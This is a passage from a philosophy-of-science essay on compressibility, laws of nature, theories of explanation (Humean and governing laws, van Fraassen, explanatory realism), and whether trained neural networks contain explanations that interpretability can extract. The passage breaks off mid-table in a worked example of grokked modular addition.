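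McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered that this method can't shorten an infinite set of data, because the list of corrections would be infinite too. Wheeler replies that nobody has established that the universe contains an infinite amount of data. A simpler response is to count the bits per reading, as Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017) do when they define the complexity of an endless sequence in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*. For the gas, the number of bits per reading falls from 16.6 to 2.3 however many readings the physicist takes.

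McAllister's claim is therefore too strong. Wheeler points out that the first digits of physical measurements also count against it, since they are 1 about 30 per cent of the time and 9 less than 5 per cent of the time. That alone would let a program shorten a long list of first digits by about nine per cent. But McAllister is right that the gas law doesn't generate the readings, and that 2,300 bits of the list remain which the law doesn't help to shorten. He thinks laws pick out patterns that data exhibit with a certain amount of noise, and Twardy, Gardner and Dowe could agree that the gas law does this.

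In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how such a pattern can be real even if the data don't fit it exactly. He printed the same picture of black and white bars six times, using 900 dots and varying the amount of noise. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone can think of it. For a picture like his, the description would be "bars, except for these dots". The table shows roughly how many bits it takes to specify the exceptions when noise has reversed the colours of dots at random.

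| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits to specify them | Bits for a full listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 900 |
| 10% | 420 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 33% | 820 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

At 10 per cent noise, describing the bars still shortens the listing by about half. At 33 per cent, the saving may hardly exceed the length of that description, and at 50 per cent the dots contain no trace of the bars. Compressibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the pattern and the exceptions to it can have separate explanations. The instructions to the printer explain why one strip is mostly black and the next mostly white. A stray white dot in a black strip may have a cause of its own, such as a speck of dust.

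### Short rules and long records

Even a perfect law with no noise can fail to shorten the record of what happens. In Chibbaro and Vulpiani's example, we start with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly double it and drop the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, we get 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. For each number, including the first, we write down a 1 if it is at least a half and a 0 otherwise. This record is the starting number in binary, because doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left.

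The binary digits of 0.3 soon repeat, so that record has a short program. But the digits of almost every number between 0 and 1 are incompressible, so the record is incompressible for almost every starting point, even though the rule takes one line to state and fixes every entry. Chibbaro and Vulpiani say the complexity was already in the initial condition. Many real systems that magnify small differences, such as the weather, resemble this one.

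The law shortens the description of the outcomes *given* the conditions. If a researcher shines light into a block of glass at a thousand randomly chosen angles, nobody can compress her list of angles. But with that list and one number, the glass's refractive index, she can use Snell's law to calculate the thousand angles at which the light travels inside the glass. Chibbaro and Vulpiani accept that this counts as compression. It also fits scientific practice, since scientists usually take the conditions of an experiment as given when they explain its outcome. A defender of the unification account can therefore accept that whole records are often incompressible, and require only that outcomes have a short description given the conditions.

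Wheeler hopes for more than this, suggesting that the whole history of the universe might have a short description even if the data from any small part of it don't. His example comes from cellular automata, which are arrangements of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. One such rule, rule 30, produces a very irregular pattern from a single black cell. The example makes a short description of the universe conceivable but gives little reason to believe there is one, and Snell's law explains the refracted angles either way.

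### Simple behaviour from complicated detail

A large-scale fact can have a short description even when the underlying detail has none, as with the number of 7s in a table of random digits.

Physics provides more surprising cases, in which quite different materials behave alike at large scales. Carbon dioxide under pressure can exist as a liquid and a vapour side by side, but only below 31 degrees Celsius. As the temperature rises towards that point, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly as the cube root of the number of degrees remaining, so coming eight times closer halves the difference. Certain magnets weaken in the same way as they approach the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Physicists call this shared behaviour universality. Close to such a temperature, fluctuations extend over distances far greater than the size of a molecule, and the details that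 distinguish a fluid from a magnet no longer affect the large-scale behaviour.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied how a system's details stop mattering. In one of their models, a particle on a line stays where it is or hops up to three places to the left or right at each step. The model's seven parameters are the probabilities of these moves. The researchers calculated how much a small change in the parameters would alter what an observer sees. After one step, all seven matter equally. After several steps, a few combinations matter much more than the rest, and these correspond to how fast the number of particles grows or shrinks, how fast the particles drift and how quickly they spread out.

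Two versions of this model show the effect. In one, all seven moves are equally likely. In the other, the particle never moves exactly two places, and the remaining five moves are equally likely. The versions differ obviously after one step, but both have zero average drift and the same rate of spreading. After 100 steps, the chance of finding the particle within 20 places of its starting point is about 69.4 per cent in both, with a difference of only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

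Machta and colleagues found something similar in a 13-parameter model of a magnet. As they looked at fewer of its sites, only two combinations of parameters stayed important, those measuring the outside magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature. Models from other fields, including one of signalling inside cells, also depend mainly on a few combinations. In several, measuring the least important combination would take billions of times as much data as measuring the most important one.

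This helps explain why people could describe diffusion before they knew anything about molecules, but the evidence is about models, and scientists choose which models to build. Machta and colleagues point out that the pattern doesn't appear in experiments that measure one parameter at a time. Outside physics, even when few combinations of parameters matter, there is often no systematic way to derive the simpler model. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) notes that the standard procedure usually works only for systems that look similar at different scales, or have a closely related symmetry.

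A system's states can also have a simpler description, besides its parameters, a distinction that *Invariance before structure* (2026) applies to trained neural networks. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for simpler descriptions of states in the most basic cellular automata. Each consists of a row of black and white cells. At every step, a cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Here are two of them, with B for black and W for white:

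| Left, middle, right | BBB | BBW | BWB | BWW | WBB | WBW | WWB | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the middle cell, rule 146 | B | W | W | B | W | W | B | W |
| New colour of the middle cell, rule 128 | B | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |

Stephen Wolfram, who numbered these rules, thought that many automata with complicated behaviour cannot be predicted by any shortcut. To know what such a system will look like after a million steps, one has to run it for about a million steps. He believed that such systems are common in nature and that this is why complex things are hard to understand.

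Israeli and Goldenfeld answered that people seldom want to know the colour of every cell. They divided the row into groups of equal size and replaced each group with a single broad cell, using some scheme to choose its colour. A scheme passed their test only if running the original rule and then simplifying gave the same row as simplifying first and then running a new rule, whatever the starting row.

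Rule 146 produces rows that look random. Suppose we take cells in threes and call a group black only if all three cells are black. Under the rule's table, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Three steps earlier, there must have been nine, which means that the group and both its neighbours were entirely black. So every three steps, the groups change as they would in one step of rule 128, under which black patches shrink steadily and nothing else happens. The small-scale disorder remains, but it doesn't affect how long a large black patch lasts.

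Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. Some of these descriptions are exactly right but not very useful. Under rule 110, for example, certain sequences of cells can never reappear after the start. If we colour a group black only when it contains such a sequence, we can predict with complete accuracy that every group will be white from then on, but this description leaves out everything interesting. Another description of rule 110 leaves out almost nothing, because it merges just two of the 64 possible groups of six cells.

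The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had found no coarse description for these rules only because they ran out of computing power. There are 65,534 ways to sort groups of four cells into black and white, leaving aside those that make every group the same colour, but over four billion for groups of five. The exceptions therefore don't show that some simple rules have no coarse description. Not all of them behave in complicated ways either, since rule 154 behaves quite simply.

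Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells in pairs, which gave each pair four possible states, and could reduce these to two for about a third of the 256 rules. With randomly chosen rules for four-state cells, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. Coarse descriptions were common among the 256 rules because the behavior of the pairs came from a short rule that was the same for every cell. In a world without such constraints, looking at a larger scale would seldom yield a simpler description.

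### Zip files and single events

Explanation requires more than compression. A zip program shortens a file partly by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. A zipped copy of a century of tide tables could be much smaller than the original and restore every figure, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the Moon's effect on the tides.

The zip program compresses badly, and a much shorter program would arguably have to use the law of gravity, but even the best compression lacks something that explanation needs. A list of the heights of flagpoles and the lengths of their shadows shrinks by about the same amount whether we keep the heights and calculate the shadows or the other way round, but only the heights explain anything. Kitcher tried to recover this difference from unification alone. He argued that we already explain the sizes of objects by how they came about,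 including objects that cast no shadow, so deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding any conclusions. His argument depends on some objects being unlit, yet a shadow would fail to explain a flagpole's height even if everything in the universe stood in sunlight. The height explains the shadow because the shadow depends on the pole, and a short description may not reveal that dependence.

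The other objection is that an irregular event can have a cause. In 1954, a meteorite crashed through the roof of a house in Alabama and bruised a woman named Ann Hodges. The meteorite explains the bruise, even though the world's bruises show no pattern involving meteorites. Friedman and Kitcher could reply that the event is less irregular than it seems, because heavy objects regularly bruise the people they hit.

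That reply doesn't apply to the spring that follows a rule of its own and breaks the first time anyone stretches it. If dependence is enough for explanation, the spring's pull has an explanation. On the unification account it has none, because no other case resembles it. Kitcher accepted the general consequence, since he thought that facts about causes derive from facts about which patterns unify best. This seems backwards, because whether the spring would have pulled less if someone had stretched it less doesn't appear to depend on how many other springs behave similarly.

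Compressibility is also hard to apply to one event. The program "Print 7" is a short description of a single 7, whatever produced it. Only long records can be much longer than their shortest descriptions. So a particular event can have an explanation in a world whose record is incompressible, at least if facts about what would have happened otherwise don't consist of patterns in that record. But explaining a regularity requires that the world contain one.

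### Finding and following a short description

Compressibility matters much more for discovery. Investigators see only part of the record and can draw conclusions about the rest only if the two parts share a pattern. But the existence of a short description doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. No program can work out the algorithmic complexity of every string, and ordinary tools miss even very simple structure. *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* demonstrates this with a tiny program that generates seemingly random numbers. Compressing the program's output with gzip gives a poor estimate of the program's length.

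Chibbaro and Vulpiani calculate how hard it can be to find a law from data alone. One way to predict a system's behavior is to find a past occasion when it was in nearly the same state and see what happened next. If the two states must match to within about one part in a hundred on each variable, a system with six variables needs roughly a trillion observations. At one per second, collecting them would take more than 30,000 years. With eight variables, it would take over 300 million years. A short law could govern the system all that time without anyone being able to find it from the data.

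They conclude that people can understand the world mainly because of some lucky facts, such as the weak influence of distant events and the separation of processes at different scales. Weather forecasters succeed by combining observations with the theory of fluids and with models for different scales, not by searching old records for a matching day. So discovery needs a short description that people can also reach from small samples, which is partly why the forms of independence that Weinberger and colleagues list are so useful.

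*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) distinguishes the length of a model from the length of the data when described using that model. A model with enormously many parameters may predict so well that the data need hardly any corrections, but nobody can remember it, check it or teach it. The paper calls this opaque understanding and contrasts it with elegant understanding, in which a simple model also predicts well. People who want only forecasts may be content with opaque understanding, though it is doubtful whether they understand much.

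A short model isn't always enough, either. A child can learn rule 30 in a few minutes. Suppose someone starts it from a single black cell and asks why the middle cell is black after a million steps. The rule and the starting row explain the result, but following that explanation would mean checking hundreds of billions of cells one by one. To understand the result, a person would need a shorter calculation, perhaps one based on a pattern at a larger scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't find such a pattern for rule 30.

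## How real the required structure has to be

A pinch of table salt turns a gas flame yellow because salt contains sodium. This regularity is simple to state and holds for flames anywhere. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether anything *makes* the next flame burn yellow, or whether it will just be one more instance of the pattern. Some philosophers think a pattern explains nothing unless a law brings it about. Others think explanation needs no special structure, since what explains what depends on who is asking and why.

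### Laws that govern and laws that summarise

On the Humean view of laws, the world fundamentally consists of particular facts about which basic properties occur at which places and times. Loewer defends this view in *Two Accounts of Laws and Time* and calls the whole arrangement the Humean mosaic. Nothing in one region of the mosaic forces anything to happen in another. Two worlds with the same mosaic would also have the same laws, the same causes and the same facts about what would have happened if things had been different. In Lewis's account, the standard version of the view, the laws are the generalisations in the best summary of the world.

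On governing views, laws exist in addition to events. Tim Maudlin treats them as a basic part of reality that produces later states of the world from earlier ones. David Armstrong thought a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, so that containing sodium would necessitate burning yellow.

An example by Michael Tooley, which Carroll discusses in *Nailed to Hume's Cross?*, separates the two views. In the example, a world has ten kinds of basic particle, and therefore 55 kinds of two-particle interaction. Physicists there have found laws for 54 of them. The remaining kind is between X particles and Y particles, which never meet. There could apparently be a law that X and Y particles destroy each other on meeting, or a law that they bond, and the world's history would be the same either way. A Humean has to deny this, because on the Humean view the laws can't differ unless some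 event does.

Armstrong can accept both possibilities, but Carroll complains that we know little about Armstrong's necessitation relation besides its name. Carroll himself proposes that laws are the regularities that hold because of nature, and he doesn't try to define "because" in simpler terms. Lange's account in terms of stable sets also rejects the Humean view without adding anything that governs. So even a successful argument against the Humean view wouldn't show that laws govern.

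### The circularity argument

The best-known argument of that kind is that Humean laws would explain in a circle. Armstrong gave a version of it in 1983 and Maudlin a sharper one in 2007. For a single yellow flame, it runs:

1. On the Humean view, particular events make the sodium regularity a law, so the yellowness of this flame helps to explain the law.
2. The law helps to explain why this flame is yellow.
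3. If one fact helps to explain a second, and the second helps to explain a third, then the first helps to explain the third.
4. So the yellowness of this flame helps to explain itself.
5. No fact can help to explain itself. So if laws explain events, the Humean view is false.

Loewer answers that "explain" changes meaning between the first two steps. The flame explains the law metaphysically, by being part of what the law consists in. The law explains the flame scientifically, which typically means showing why an event happened by citing earlier events and laws. In his example, the quantum state of a lump of radium and the laws make it likely to emit alpha particles. That explains the emission scientifically, but it doesn't tell us what the emission consists in. If the two explanations are of different kinds, we can't chain them together as the third step does.

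Lange (2012), in *Grounding, scientific explanation, and Humean laws*, replies that the two kinds do combine. Suppose a balloon expands because the pressure inside it is greater than the pressure outside. That difference consists in the two pressures having the values they have, and each of those values helps to explain the expansion. The pressure inside consists in turn in the forces with which gas molecules strike the rubber, and these forces also help to explain the expansion. Lange draws a general principle from such cases:

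*If D helps to make it the case that E, and E helps to explain F scientifically, then D helps to explain F scientifically.*

On the Humean view, the yellowness of the flame helps to make the regularity a law, and the law scientifically explains why the flame is yellow. By Lange's principle, the flame's yellowness then scientifically explains itself, so Loewer's distinction no longer prevents the circle. Lange adds that philosophers already rely on this principle elsewhere, for example in thinking about random genetic drift. Biologists use drift to explain why a trait has become more or less common than they expected. Drift can't be that departure itself, because the departure would then explain itself.

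### The weakest step

Lange doesn't claim to have proved his principle, and several philosophers have looked for counterexamples. Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski (2023), in *Transitivity and Humeanism about Laws*, recount one by Michael Townsen Hicks and Peter van Elswyk. A lion's position helps to explain why there are so few prey animals nearby, and the position of one electron in its body is part of what makes up the lion's position. But the electron's position doesn't explain the shortage of prey, because the lion would still have scared them off if the electron had been somewhere else.

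In 2018, Lange answered that every explanation contains a contrast. The electron helps to explain why the lion has exactly these particles rather than all of them but one, while the prey are scarce because there is a lion rather than no lion. Explanations combine only if their contrasts match, and these don't, so the electron doesn't help to explain why the prey are scarce.

Hicks later rejected the second step instead. Following Bradford Skow, he considers a rock that falls one metre and hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second. The height of the drop explains the speed. The law connecting height with speed explains why the height is a reason for the speed, not the speed itself. This fits the earlier conclusion that explaining a particular event requires only stable dependence, because what the flame's colour depends on is the sodium.

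Rejecting this step still leaves a smaller circle. In *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature* (2023), Lange argues that the flame's yellowness helps make the regularity a law, and that the regularity can explain the flame because it is a law. The flame would then help something else to explain it, which Lange considers just as unacceptable as the flame explaining itself. Both links in this circle are metaphysical, so Loewer's distinction doesn't affect it.

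Lange's treatment of the lion suggests an answer. The electron is irrelevant to the prey because the lion would have been there without it. Likewise, if nobody had lit this flame, all the other sodium flames would still have made the regularity a law. If the flame had burned green, the regularity would have been false. But Lange's new argument concerns why the regularity is a law rather than a true accident, and the flame is yellow in either case. Hicks makes a similar point. Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski reply that the relevant contrast is between this flame and some fact outside the mosaic. That makes the premise trivially true, as they say themselves, but it no longer identifies any difference the flame makes.

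A Humean law can be compared to a driving convention. Tom drives on the left because that is the convention in Britain, and the convention consists partly in people's driving on the left, Tom included. Yet nobody concludes that Tom's driving on the left today explains itself. Critics of the Humean view will point out that other drivers influence Tom, who doesn't want to crash into them, whereas no flame makes another flame yellow. That is true, but it amounts to complaining that Humean laws don't make anything happen, which Humeans accept. The two sides were already arguing about whether an explanation must cite something that makes things happen.

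The third step, which chains the two explanations together, is therefore the weakest. The balloon example supports it less than it seems to. The pressure inside helps explain the expansion because the balloon would have expanded less if that pressure had been lower, and we can see this without any general principle about what consists in what.

Humeans can also say why the chain of explanation breaks. Bhogal (2020), in *Nomothetic Explanation and Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, and Duguid (2021) defend the distinction between scientific and metaphysical explanation. As Lange reports their argument, a law explains an event by fitting it into a pattern that covers many others. If we break the law up into its instances, we lose the pattern, so the instances don't inherit the law's power to explain. Dorst, in *Humean Laws, Explanatory Circularity, and the Aim of Scientific Explanation*, argues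 that the two kinds of explanation have different aims. On his view, Humeans should hold that scientists value explanatory theories because they help with prediction, which metaphysicians don't aim at.

A Humean who accepts this defence must say that explaining an event by a law means fitting it into a pattern, and the zip file and flagpole examples showed that fitting facts into patterns is not always enough to explain them. She can add that the event must depend on what we cite, but she has to hold that this dependence also consists in facts about the mosaic.

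Governing views better explain why a fundamental regularity holds everywhere. Maudlin can say that a law produces every instance, while a Humean has to accept the regularity without an explanation. But the law itself then has no explanation, and nobody can say how it produces anything. Loewer points out that Maudlin's account also takes as fundamental everything the Humean account does, plus laws and a built-in direction of time.

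### Van Fraassen's why-questions

Bas van Fraassen thinks that explanation requires far less than either side in this dispute supposes. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he held that science aims only to be right about what people can observe, and that explaining something is using such a theory to answer a why-question. He analysed a why-question into three parts:

- The *topic* is the fact that the question is about, such as Adam's eating the apple.
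- The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind. She may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, or why Adam ate it rather than Eve.
- The *relevance relation* determines what sort of fact would count as an answer. She may want the events that led up to Adam's eating the apple, or the purpose he had in eating it.

A direct answer says that the topic, rather than any of the alternatives, is true because of some further fact. It is correct only if the topic and that fact are true, the alternatives are false, and the fact stands in the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other relevant answers.

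The contrast class can determine whether a why-question has an answer. Paresis is a brain disease that affects some people with untreated syphilis. If someone asks why the mayor has paresis when his neighbours don't, "He had syphilis" is a good answer. If the question is why he has it when most other people with untreated syphilis don't, there may be no answer.

Van Fraassen used a short story to argue that context can even reverse the direction of an explanation. The narrator is having tea with a French nobleman on his terrace when the shadow of a tower reaches them and the air turns cold. The narrator asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The nobleman explains that he built the tower in 1930, on the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high, and its height and the sun determine the length of the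 shadow.

That evening a maid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the place where the nobleman killed a servant he had been madly in love with. He had first declared his love to her on the terrace, and he vowed that the tower's shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset. Van Fraassen argued that in the maid's story the shadow explains the tower's height, because the tower had to be that high for its shadow to reach the terrace.

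But even if the maid is right, the nobleman's wish for a long shadow explains the height, and he had that wish before the tower existed. If he had wanted a shorter shadow, he would have built a shorter tower. If new trees to the west had later blocked the evening sun, there would have been no shadow, but the tower would have been just as high. The story shows that people's purposes can be part of an explanation, but not that an effect can explain its cause.

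In 1987, Kitcher and Salmon made a more general objection. If any relation can be the relevance relation, then any truth can help to explain any other. They imagined someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than another day that year or not in that year at all. The questioner counts only the influence of the stars as relevant, and the answer is a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth.

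Van Fraassen could reply that the sky doesn't favour that date over any other. But we already know that Kennedy died that day, so we have to set some of our knowledge aside before asking what the answer favours, and van Fraassen left it largely open how much. One can also rig an answer without astrology. "Jupiter was in such a place, and either Jupiter wasn't there or Kennedy died on 22 November" is true if Jupiter was there, and it implies the date of his death. If the questioner counts nothing else as relevant, this answer has no competitors.

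Van Fraassen did require that anything relevant to an explanation be relevant according to science. This excludes astrology, whose predictions fail, as long as he requires the science to be right about what people observe. It doesn't exclude explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow, because the optics is correct. To exclude that, he needs to appeal to the fact that the shadow's length depends on the flagpole's height and not the reverse. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that he had an excellent theory of the pragmatics of explanation, meaning how context affects what people ask and accept, but that explanation can't be only a matter of context.

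### Dependence behind explanations

One view, which falls between governing laws and van Fraassen's questions, is that an explanation is correct only if a dependence relation in the world backs it. Jaegwon Kim called this explanatory realism, and David-Hillel Ruben defended a similar view in *Explaining Explanation* (1990). "The ink spilled because he knocked the desk" is correct if the knock caused the spill, whatever the speaker's interests. Kim stressed that the relation needn't be causal. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that instant, however far away she was. Her becoming a widow depended on his death, though no signal had to reach her.

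This view is compatible with van Fraassen's and supplies what his lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Naomi Thompson's proposal that some explanations are pairs of questions and answers. In her proposal, both are sensitive to context, and relations of dependence help determine which answers are correct. An artist and a schoolchild who ask what makes a Rothko painting red may need different answers, because only the artist has a concept of that exact shade. But neither should accept an answer about the price of the frame, because the painting's color doesn't depend on it.

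Critics doubt that every explanation has a separate relation backing it. For example, it is cold and wet today because it is cold and because it is wet, but no mechanism produces the combined fact from the coldness and the wetness. Some philosophers say that the combined fact consists in the other two, and that consisting in them is the same as being explained by them in this way. But if the relation is the explanation itself, it can't be an independent check on whether the explanation is correct.

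Some explanations also rely on mathematical facts. A mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by three. Her failure depends on the number of strawberries, since with 24 she could have given each child eight. It is much less clear that her failure depends on the arithmetic, because 23 couldn't have been divisible by three.

Defenders of the unification account deny that an explanation requires any underlying relation in the world. Like Kitcher, they then have to say why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse.

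Researchers can test whether one variable causes another by intervening. A further objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that we have no comparable way to tell whether we have chosen the right variables when the dependence isn't causal. Nobody can do an experiment to find out whether Xanthippe's widowhood depends on Socrates' death alone or on the marriage and the death together.

These objections count against the claim that a single kind of relation backs every explanation, but not against the more modest claim that an explanation of an event must cite something without which, in the relevant comparison, things would have gone differently. The modest claim also leaves open what dependence ultimately is, so Maudlin can say that governing laws produce it, and Loewer that it consists in patterns in the mosaic.

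### The agent's point of view

Dependence has a direction, and some philosophers suspect that the direction comes partly from us. Maudlin makes it part of time itself. Loewer can't do that, so he follows David Albert and traces it to the extremely orderly state in which the universe began, which is why the world contains records of the past and none of the future. For example, a woman's decision today can make a difference to where she spends next summer, but photographs and credit card receipts already fix whether she spent last summer in Paris or London.

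In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) ties causation more closely to people. He and Peter Menzies had argued in 1993 that we understand causes through our experience of doing one thing to bring about another, much as we understand colours through seeing them. On a familiar account, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. Sunsets before there were eyes can still count as red on this account, because we apply our present standards to the distant past. Price thinks that we apply our concept of a cause in the same way to places where nobody could ever act.

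Woodward agrees that people developed the concept of causation because they can manipulate things, but he thinks that a causal relationship would hold even if people had never existed. He calls the idea that our interests create it "a bizarre and magical way of thinking". He also objects that a free action isn't always an intervention. If a doctor freely chooses to give patients a useless drug, they may recover because of the placebo effect and not because of the drug.

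Price accepts the point about the drug. He compares it to learning that a tie can look the wrong colour in a shop's artificial light. In both cases, people start from their own experience and learn to correct it.

Woodward also worries about causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the movements of continental plates. Menzies and Price said that these causes resemble ones we can manipulate, such as those in the small models seismologists use. Woodward answers that a small model can look right and still leave out processes that matter only on a large scale, so the resemblance we need is already a causal one. Price replies that Woodward also has to extend causal claims from the laboratory to the inside of the Sun, and that whatever entitles Woodward to do so entitles Price too.

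Price asks us to imagine a distant region of the universe where disorder increases in the opposite direction to ours, and where agents remember what we would call their future. They would act towards what we call the past, and they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. Price compares this to the word "foreigner", which people on each side of a border apply to those on the other without either side being mistaken. Foreigners are real, but being foreign is less objective than people may have thought before they travelled.

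This comparison concedes a good deal to Woodward. Once we know who is speaking, who is a foreigner is a matter of fact that no change of attitude will alter. The reversed agents could also agree with us about which quantities vary together and which are independent. On the farms in the earlier example, the pattern of independence among fertiliser, rainfall and harvest picks out a direction without reference to any agent. In the reversed region such patterns would presumably point the other way in time, as would the agents' memories and plans. The remaining dispute is over whether the direction of causation consists in this pattern, or whether one end of the pattern is a cause only from an agent's perspective.

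Our interests affect causal claims in everyday life too. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city, even if the patient would have lived had the stranger brought them. Woodward grants that whom we blame depends on which possibilities we take seriously. But our choice among the things the death depended on doesn't make the death depend on them.

### Facts without an explanation

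Both sides in each of these disputes leave some facts unexplained, and they can do so while still explaining others. According to the principle of sufficient reason, which is most closely associated with Leibniz, every fact has an explanation. Michael Della Rocca defends it with the example of a balance that has equal weights on either side. We infer that it will stay level because nothing could explain its tipping one way rather than the other. This treats an unexplained tilt as impossible, and Della Rocca sees no principled way to limit such reasoning to some cases. But our reason to expect this of balances is our experience of them, which doesn't justify expecting it of everything. The exact timing of radioactive decays may have no explanation, yet the physics of radium explains a great deal. An explanation can also succeed when its own starting point has no explanation. Sodium explained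 the yellow flame long before anyone could explain why sodium burns yellow. Shamik Dasgupta defends a more limited principle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. He sets aside facts for which the question "why?" doesn't properly arise, such as facts about what it is to be a certain kind of thing, and holds that every other fact ultimately rests on facts like these. Even if he is right, the success of particular explanations doesn't establish his principle, so we would need his argument to know it.

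### The constraint that everyone accepts

Suppose someone says that the flame is yellow because today is Tuesday. Maudlin can say that no law links colours to weekdays, and Loewer can say that no good summary of the mosaic links the two. Kim would find no dependence to back the claim. For Price, choosing a different day isn't a way of changing the colour. Van Fraassen would say that its being Tuesday doesn't favour yellow over green, since sodium flames are yellow on other days as well. All five would reject the answer for reasons that have to do with how flames behave. Even on van Fraassen's account, the questioner's choice of what to ask about doesn't make colours vary with weekdays.

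Humeans and believers in governing laws disagree about what this constraint consists in. Experiments can't settle the dispute, because the two sides agree about every event that happens. The argument from success can't settle it either, because the same explanations succeed on both views. In Tooley's ten-particle world, X and Y particles never meet. Believers in governing laws think there may be a fact about what would happen if they did, while Humeans think nothing in that world's history determines it. Because the particles never meet, no explanation of anything that happens there depends on who is right.

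The dispute matters to anyone who wants to explain regularities that hold everywhere. But a chemist can find out that a flame's colour depends on the sodium by burning copper instead, which gives a green flame. She doesn't first have to decide whether a law compels either flame to burn as it does.

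## Whether training gives a network a structure to explain

The argument from success has a version for neural networks. Some networks correctly label photographs that played no part in their training, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this would be a miracle unless the networks had picked up something true about the world. They conclude that there is something inside such a network for researchers to find. Their argument runs:

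1. The world contains regularities.
2. Training data come from the world, so they contain some of the same regularities.
3. A network that does well on new data must have captured some of those regularities.
4. So the network's internal calculations contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *explanatory faithfulness* to say when researchers have extracted the right explanation. Suppose a network adds two numbers in its first layer and squares the result in its second. Given 3 and 2, it produces 5 and then 25. Someone who has seen only the inputs and outputs might propose that the network squares each number, doubles their product and adds up the results. For 3 and 2, that gives 9, 4 and 12, which also add up to 25, and the proposal matches the network's output for every pair of numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in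 outputs *behavioural* faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the values that an explanation gives for each layer to closely match the network's activations there, over a stated range of inputs. The proposal fails this test because the first layer produces 5, not 9, 4 and 12.

They then use the argument from success again. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of altering them, it would be a great coincidence if it were badly wrong. The argument is more convincing here than it was for the ether, because researchers can look at every intermediate value in a network.

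A faithful explanation can still be useless. A full printout of a network's calculation is perfectly faithful, so the claim that a network contains an explanation is interesting only if a much shorter faithful one exists.

### Memorising and generalising

The regularities in training data needn't be the ones engineers care about. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. A network could also identify the hospital from the X-ray almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, so the hospital alone was a good guide to the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data. They had probably learned a real regularity, but it was partly about where the X-rays were taken rather than the condition of the patients' lungs.

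A network can also fit its training data when there is no regularity to capture. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) randomly relabelled 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and lorries. Standard networks still learned the random label of every training photograph. They did no better than chance on new photographs, about 10 per cent, while the same kind of network trained on the true labels got more than 85 per cent right. So neither the design of a network nor perfect performance in training guarantees that it has learned anything general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and restrict their argument to networks that generalise.

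But a program can generalise without a compact method. One such program stores 60,000 labelled pictures of handwritten digits. When it receives a new picture, it finds the stored one whose pixels differ least and repeats that picture's label. It gets about 97 per cent of new digits right. This works only because people write their 7s in similar ways, but the program contains no short account of what 7s have in common. Each answer has an explanation ("the closest stored picture was a 7"), but the only full explanation of the program's behaviour includes all the pictures. The third step of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument may therefore be true while the fourth yields no insight.

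Some networks do contain a compact method. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112. They used about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After thousands more rounds of training, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

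Its method is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle. Then 5 is five-sevenths of a turn and 4 is four-sevenths. Together they make nine-sevenths of a turn, which ends in the same place as two-sevenths, so the answer is 2. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

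cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Here that gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of two-sevenths of a turn. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. It does the same on other circles, where each step is a larger part of a turn, and adds up the scores:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
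| Score when each step is one-seventh of a turn | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
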